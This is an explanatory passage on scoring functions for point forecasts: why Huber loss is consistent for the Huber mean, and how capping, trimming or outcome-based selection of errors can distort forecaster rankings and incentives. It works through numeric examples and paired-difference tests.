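Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives the standard test of whether a penalty suits a forecasting task. Let *S*(*x*, *y*) be the penalty for forecasting *x* when the outcome is *y*, and let *t* be the feature of the outcome's distribution that the evaluator has asked for, such as its mean. The penalty is a consistent scoring function for that feature if

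expected *S*(*t*, *Y*) ≤ expected *S*(*x*, *Y*)

for every possible forecast *x* and every distribution of the outcome *Y* under consideration. It is strictly consistent if no other forecast does equally well. A forecaster who faces a consistent score can't expect to gain by reporting anything other than the requested feature.

Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Absolute percentage error is consistent for a weighted median, in which each outcome is weighted by one divided by its size. This is why a forecast of 78 minimised the MAPE in the earlier lognormal example, although median demand was 100.

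Gneiting also shows that a penalty is consistent for a feature exactly when that feature is an optimal forecast under the penalty. Almost any penalty is therefore consistent for some feature, and what matters is whether anyone wants a forecast of that feature. The definition of consistency covers only plain means of penalties that each depend on one forecast and one outcome. It doesn't cover trimmed averages, because whether they include an error depends on the size of the other errors.

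### What Huber loss asks for

The forecast that minimises expected Huber loss is the Huber mean. It applies Huber's M-estimator to the possible outcomes of one forecast instead of to past errors, and the evaluator fixes the cap *a* in the units of the forecast. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2021) proves that Huber loss is consistent for the Huber mean under weak conditions.

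The Huber mean usually lies between the median and the mean. For an outcome with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1, it moves from one to the other as the cap rises:

| Cap *a* | Best forecast under Huber loss |
|---|---|
| Near 0 (median) | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.734 |
| 1 | 0.841 |
| 2.5 | 0.969 |
| Very large (mean) | 1.000 |

An evaluator who uses Huber loss should therefore announce the cap as well as the formula. When the cap is 0.5, a forecaster who reports the mean will score worse than an equally well-informed one who reports 0.734.

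No comparable score is strictly consistent for the trimmed mean of the outcomes alone. Gneiting describes a necessary condition for such a score: if two distributions share a feature's value, any mixture of them must share it too. Suppose one outcome is certain to be 0, and another is −12 with probability 35% and 3 with probability 65%. With 25% trimmed at each end, both have a trimmed mean of 0, but an equal mixture of the two has a trimmed mean of 0.45, so the condition fails. *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019) avoids this problem for range value at risk, a financial risk measure that averages the quantiles between two levels. The forecaster also reports the two quantiles, and the score assesses all three numbers together.

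### Finding the better system when observations contain spikes

Taggart, Jack and colleagues (2020), in *Huber loss as a scoring function*, tested how well different penalties cope with faulty observations. They simulated two years of daily forecasts from two systems. System A's true errors were normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while system B's forecasts were 0.5 too high on average, with the same spread. They then tested at the 5% level whether A was better. In a further run, each observation had a 3% chance of a measurement spike of +5. The Huber cap was 1.5, larger than most true errors but much smaller than a spike.

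| Score | Chance of detecting that A is better, clean data | With spikes | A's expected lead, clean data | With spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 92% | 22% | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| Absolute error | 90% | 75% | 0.098 | 0.080 |
| Huber loss | 92% | 70% | 0.107 | 0.082 |

The last two columns follow from the set-up and help explain the collapse under squared error. On a day with a spike, A appears to be about 5 too low and B only about 4.5 too low, so B's squared error is about 4.75 lower. Spikes occur on only 3% of days, but they remove more than half of A's lead and make the daily differences much more variable. B's advantage on such a day is only 0.75 under Huber loss and 0.5 under absolute error.

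Huber loss matched squared error on clean data and did slightly worse than absolute error on data with spikes. The example rather favours robust scores, because the spikes go in the same direction as B's bias. Spikes of −5 would have raised A's expected lead under squared error to 0.40 instead of reducing it.

In *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, Naveau and Bessac (2018) instead build a model of the measurement errors into the score. This keeps the original target, but the evaluator needs to know roughly what errors the instruments make.

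### Temperature forecasts at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology

The Bureau adopted Huber loss to compare its meteorologists' official forecasts with automated ones. For daily maximum temperature it had never told forecasters which feature to report or which score to minimise. As Taggart recounts, a team there worked backwards from what the public seemed to mind. Errors of about 1°C bothered few people and errors of 4 or 5°C did, but an error of 9°C was hardly worse for the Bureau's reputation than one of 8°C. The team stated two preferences:

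- Five errors of 1°C are better than four perfect forecasts and an error of 4°C.
- An error of 9°C and a perfect forecast are better than errors of 8°C and 4°C.

| Errors (°C) | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Mean Huber loss, cap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 9, 0 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 11.25 |
| 8, 4 | 6 | 40 | 13.5 |

Absolute error violates the first preference and squared error the second. Huber loss with a cap of 3°C satisfies both, so the team chose it. The Bureau has since used it for minimum temperature, hourly temperature, dew point and wind speed, with a suitable cap for each. The evidence about public opinion was anecdotal, but the team sensibly decided which errors mattered before choosing a penalty to match.

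The Huber mean can also be the right forecast for a business decision. Taggart and colleagues give the example of Joe, who sells ice cream at a stadium if the next day looks warm enough. Setting up costs $120. Sales bring in $40 for each degree above 17°C, up to $240, when the cart is empty. Joe therefore breaks even at 20°C, and his profit or loss reaches its limit of $120 at 3°C either side of that. His best rule is to sell whenever the Huber mean with a cap of 3°C is above 20°C. The mean would be a worse guide because it gives weight to extreme heat, when Joe has no more ice cream to sell.

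### Capping each error

Huber loss keeps rising with the size of the error. A fixed cap stops the penalty from rising beyond some point, and this can move the best forecast a long way.

Suppose demand will be 0, 10 or 20 units, with probabilities 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. The table gives the expected penalty for several forecasts under three scores. The capped error and Huber loss both use a limit of 5.

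| Forecast | Absolute error | Absolute error capped at 5 | Huber loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | **3.00** | 40.0 |
| 9 | 7.7 | 4.00 | **28.0** |
| 10 | **7.5** | 3.75 | 28.1 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 3.25 | 44.4 |

A forecast of 10, the median, has the lowest expected absolute error. Under the cap, every miss of 5 or more gets the same penalty, so the best forecast is 0, the most likely single outcome. A shop that uses this forecast will order nothing, although it has a 60% chance of selling at least 10 units. The best forecast returns to 10 only if the cap exceeds about 14.3.

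Huber loss avoids that jump. Its target, the Huber mean, usually lies between the median and the mean, but in the example it is 9, below both the mean (9.5) and the median (10).

A capped penalty is reasonable if the real loss also stops rising once an error is large enough. For example, a courier that refunds the whole fee for any parcel more than an hour late pays the same refund whether the parcel is two hours late or ten. A cap also gives forecasters little incentive to bet on one outcome if errors seldom reach it, as with the wide limits that fev-bench sets on error ratios.

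### Dropping the largest errors

Trimming goes further, because the size of a dropped error has no effect on the average. A forecaster can therefore ignore any kind of event whose frequency is below the share of largest errors that the evaluator drops.

A ferry company might compare two forecasters of passenger numbers over 100 days, five of them stormy. The first uses storm warnings and misses by 20 passengers on stormy days. Some of the warnings are false alarms, so this forecaster misses by 10 on the other days. The second never forecasts a storm, and misses by 8 on ordinary days and by 500 on stormy ones.

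| Average of absolute errors | Heeds warnings | Ignores warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.5 | 32.6 |
| Mean with each error capped at 100 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| Mean without the five largest errors | 10 | 8 |

After trimming, the rival ranks first, and it would still rank first if each stormy day's error were 5,000. Winsorising the five largest errors by rank gives the same scores, 10 and 8. The cap of 100 keeps some of the penalty for ignoring storms, which in this case is enough to keep the ranking correct.

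With a sixth stormy day, one of the rival's large errors remains after trimming. The averages become 10.1 for the forecaster who heeds warnings and 13.2 for the rival, so one extra storm reverses the ranking. The median is the most extreme form of trimming, and it can leave a forecaster with no reason to care about anything that happens less than half the time.

Here the trimmed average gives a forecaster who could predict storms a reason to stop trying, which is a separate problem from ranking two existing methods wrongly, as it did earlier.

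### Selecting cases after the outcome

Trimming is one of several procedures for selecting which cases to count after the outcomes are known. The best-studied of these is the reverse of trimming. It keeps only the extreme cases, as journalists do when they ask who predicted a crash. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated its effects in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). Their outcome has a standard normal distribution and consists of a predictable part and random noise. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. The unconditional forecaster always forecasts 0, and the extremist adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast.

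| Forecaster | MAE, all cases | MAE, largest 5% of outcomes | MSE, all cases | MSE, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the selected cases. If evaluators look only at disasters, a forecaster does well by always predicting one. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma and found that it disappears when the outcome is easy enough to predict.

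Gneiting showed that if an evaluator multiplies a consistent score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best forecast becomes the same feature of a reweighted distribution. Discarding cases by their outcome gives them a weight of zero. In the earlier example, where demand is 0, 10 or 20, the best forecast under squared error is the mean, 9.5. It falls to 3.8 if the evaluator discards every case with demand of 20, and rises to 15.8 if the evaluator discards every case with no demand.

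Trimming by the size of the error gives forecasters even more influence over their score, because their forecasts help determine which cases count. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, works through a similar situation in which a weather agency wants to know whether system B forecasts heavy rain better than the cheaper system A. The agency compares the two by squared error, and B's staff see A's forecast before issuing their own.

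| Hours that the agency assesses | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Observed rain of at least 20 mm | B forecasts the average rainfall of hours that reach 20 mm, even when rain is unlikely |
| Either forecast at least 20 mm | B raises a lower forecast to 20 if it expects 20 to score better than A's forecast |
| Either forecast or the observation at least 20 mm | As above, but B otherwise forecasts 19.9 in case heavy rain arrives |
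| A's forecast at least 20 mm | B can only be honest, but A can avoid the contest by never forecasting more than 19.9 |

Lerch and colleagues consider it safe to group cases by the forecast rather than the outcome. This is safe for checking whether honest forecasts are unbiased, but the last row of the table shows that it can fail when forecasters know the rule and have something to gain.

Taggart's solution keeps every case and splits the score. For a threshold of 20 mm, squared error divides into two parts, one emphasising performance below the threshold and the other performance above it. If the forecast and the outcome are on the same side, the whole squared error goes to that side's part. If the forecast is 15 mm and the outcome is 30 mm, the squared error of 225 splits into 125 below and 100 above. Both parts are consistent for the mean, so neither gives the forecaster a reason to report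 anything other than the mean of their predictive distribution.

In Taggart's synthetic example, two systems had almost the same mean squared error. When the error was split at a threshold of 10, one system was significantly better in the lower range and the other in the upper range. An evaluator who worries that extreme outcomes will dominate an average can report the two parts separately without discarding anything.

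### Trimming paired differences

When two methods forecast the same cases, trimming each method's errors separately can drop different cases for each. In the following ten-day example, method A is slightly better on eight ordinary days, and each method has one very bad day.

| | Days 1 to 8 (each) | Day 9 | Day 10 | Mean | 10% trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's absolute error | 5.0 | 22 | 12 | 7.40 | 5.88 |
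| B's absolute error | 5.1 | 10 | 40 | 9.08 | 5.71 |
| A minus B | −0.1 | 12 | −28 | −1.68 | −0.10 |

A has the smaller error on nine days out of ten and the smaller mean error, but B has the smaller trimmed mean. Trimming removed day 9 from A's record and day 10 from B's, which left A's error of 12 on day 10 and B's error of 10 on day 9 as the remaining errors from the bad days. Comparing errors from different days gives little evidence about which method is better.

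Subtracting first and trimming afterwards solves this problem. The last row contains the ten daily differences, and trimming them removes days 9 and 10 for both methods. The result, −0.10, favours A. Differencing also cancels much of the effect that a hard day has on both methods.

Paired differences also have an advantage concerning bias. Suppose the two methods' errors are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels A and B would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Let *L*ₐ and *L*ᵦ be the methods' penalties on one case, and let *D* = *L*ₐ − *L*ᵦ.

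1. Swapping the labels turns *D* into *L*ᵦ − *L*ₐ, which is −*D*.
2. Since the swap changes nothing in the joint distribution, *D* and −*D* have the same distribution.
3. *D* is therefore symmetric about zero, and its median and every equally trimmed mean have a target of zero. So does its mean, if it exists.

This holds however skewed the penalties are, for both squared and absolute errors. For example, if two methods have independent exponential errors with the same mean, the difference between their errors has a Laplace distribution. Trimming then makes the average difference more precise without creating a false difference between equally good methods.

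Ehm and Krüger (2017) base a test on the same idea in *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*. If the methods are equally good, changing the sign of a difference should not matter, so they flip the signs at random many times and check how unusual the actual result is. They test whole families of scores at once, but the method also works for a single score. For the ten days above, just over half of the 1,024 possible sign patterns give a mean at least as far from zero as −1.68. So the data provide almost no evidence that A is better, despite its nine wins, because two days dominate the total.

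Two methods can have the same average accuracy without their paired differences being symmetric. Suppose one method always misses by 4.8, while another misses by 2 in nine cases out of ten and by 30 in the rest. Their mean errors are equal. The paired differences, first minus second, are 2.8 in nine cases out of ten and −25.2 in the rest, so their 10% trimmed mean is 2.8 in large samples and the second method looks much better. Trimming the differences can therefore still hide rare large misses and favour a forecaster who ignores storms.

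Extreme differences between two forecasts' penalties can make the Diebold–Mariano test, which economists commonly use to compare forecasts, unreliable. The test divides the mean difference in penalties by its standard error and requires the differences to have a finite variance. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, show that with infinite variance, a test at the 5% level can wrongly reject equal accuracy up to 70% of the time, whatever the sample size. Squaring errors makes infinite variance more likely. For example, if the chance of an error larger than *x* falls like 1/*x*³, the errors have a finite variance but their squares do not.

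Frederiksen and colleagues use subsampling instead of trimming. They recalculate the test statistic on many shorter stretches of the data to estimate how much it varies. The test still addresses the original question, which is about the mean difference. In their study of risk forecasts for emerging-market currencies, the standard test found one sophisticated model better than all nine competitors. With subsampling, they could no longer reject the hypothesis that simple forecasts based on a rolling window of past data were just as good.

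### Forecasts made before the score was chosen

Much of this concerns incentives, which can't affect forecasts that already exist. The manufacturer's staff who adjusted sales forecasts between 2004 and 2007 could not have tailored them to a trimmed average that researchers calculated years later. Deliberate hedging is therefore not a concern in a one-off study of old forecasts.

The ranking can still be unfair when no forecaster tries to exploit the score. Gneiting simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price by three such forecasters. The statistician knew how the data arose and forecast the true mean each day. The optimist always forecast 5, and the pessimist always forecast 0.05.

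| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean error as a share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The pessimist narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error, and the optimist wins when the evaluator divides each error by the forecast. The statistician loses on absolute error only because they report the mean instead of the median, which minimises expected absolute error. Reporting the median would lower the statistician's score to 0.86, well below the pessimist's. An evaluator who applies a new score to old forecasts risks underrating the skill of forecasters who aimed at a different target.

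Selecting cases by their outcomes causes a similar problem. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that if evaluators look only at extreme outcomes, even well-calibrated forecasts seem to have underestimated them, whether or not anyone behaved strategically.

Choosing the score late also gives the evaluator, instead of the forecaster, the chance to manipulate the result. The sales study showed that changing the trim level alone can reverse a conclusion. To prevent this, *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) recommends fixing the score before inspecting the data.

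Few evaluations happen only once. A company that publishes a trimmed error this year will probably use it again next year, when its forecasters will know about it and can adjust their forecasts to suit it. Software can have the same effect immediately, because a program that chooses among thousands of candidate models by their trimmed error will tend to pick those that give up accuracy in rare cases to improve it in the others.
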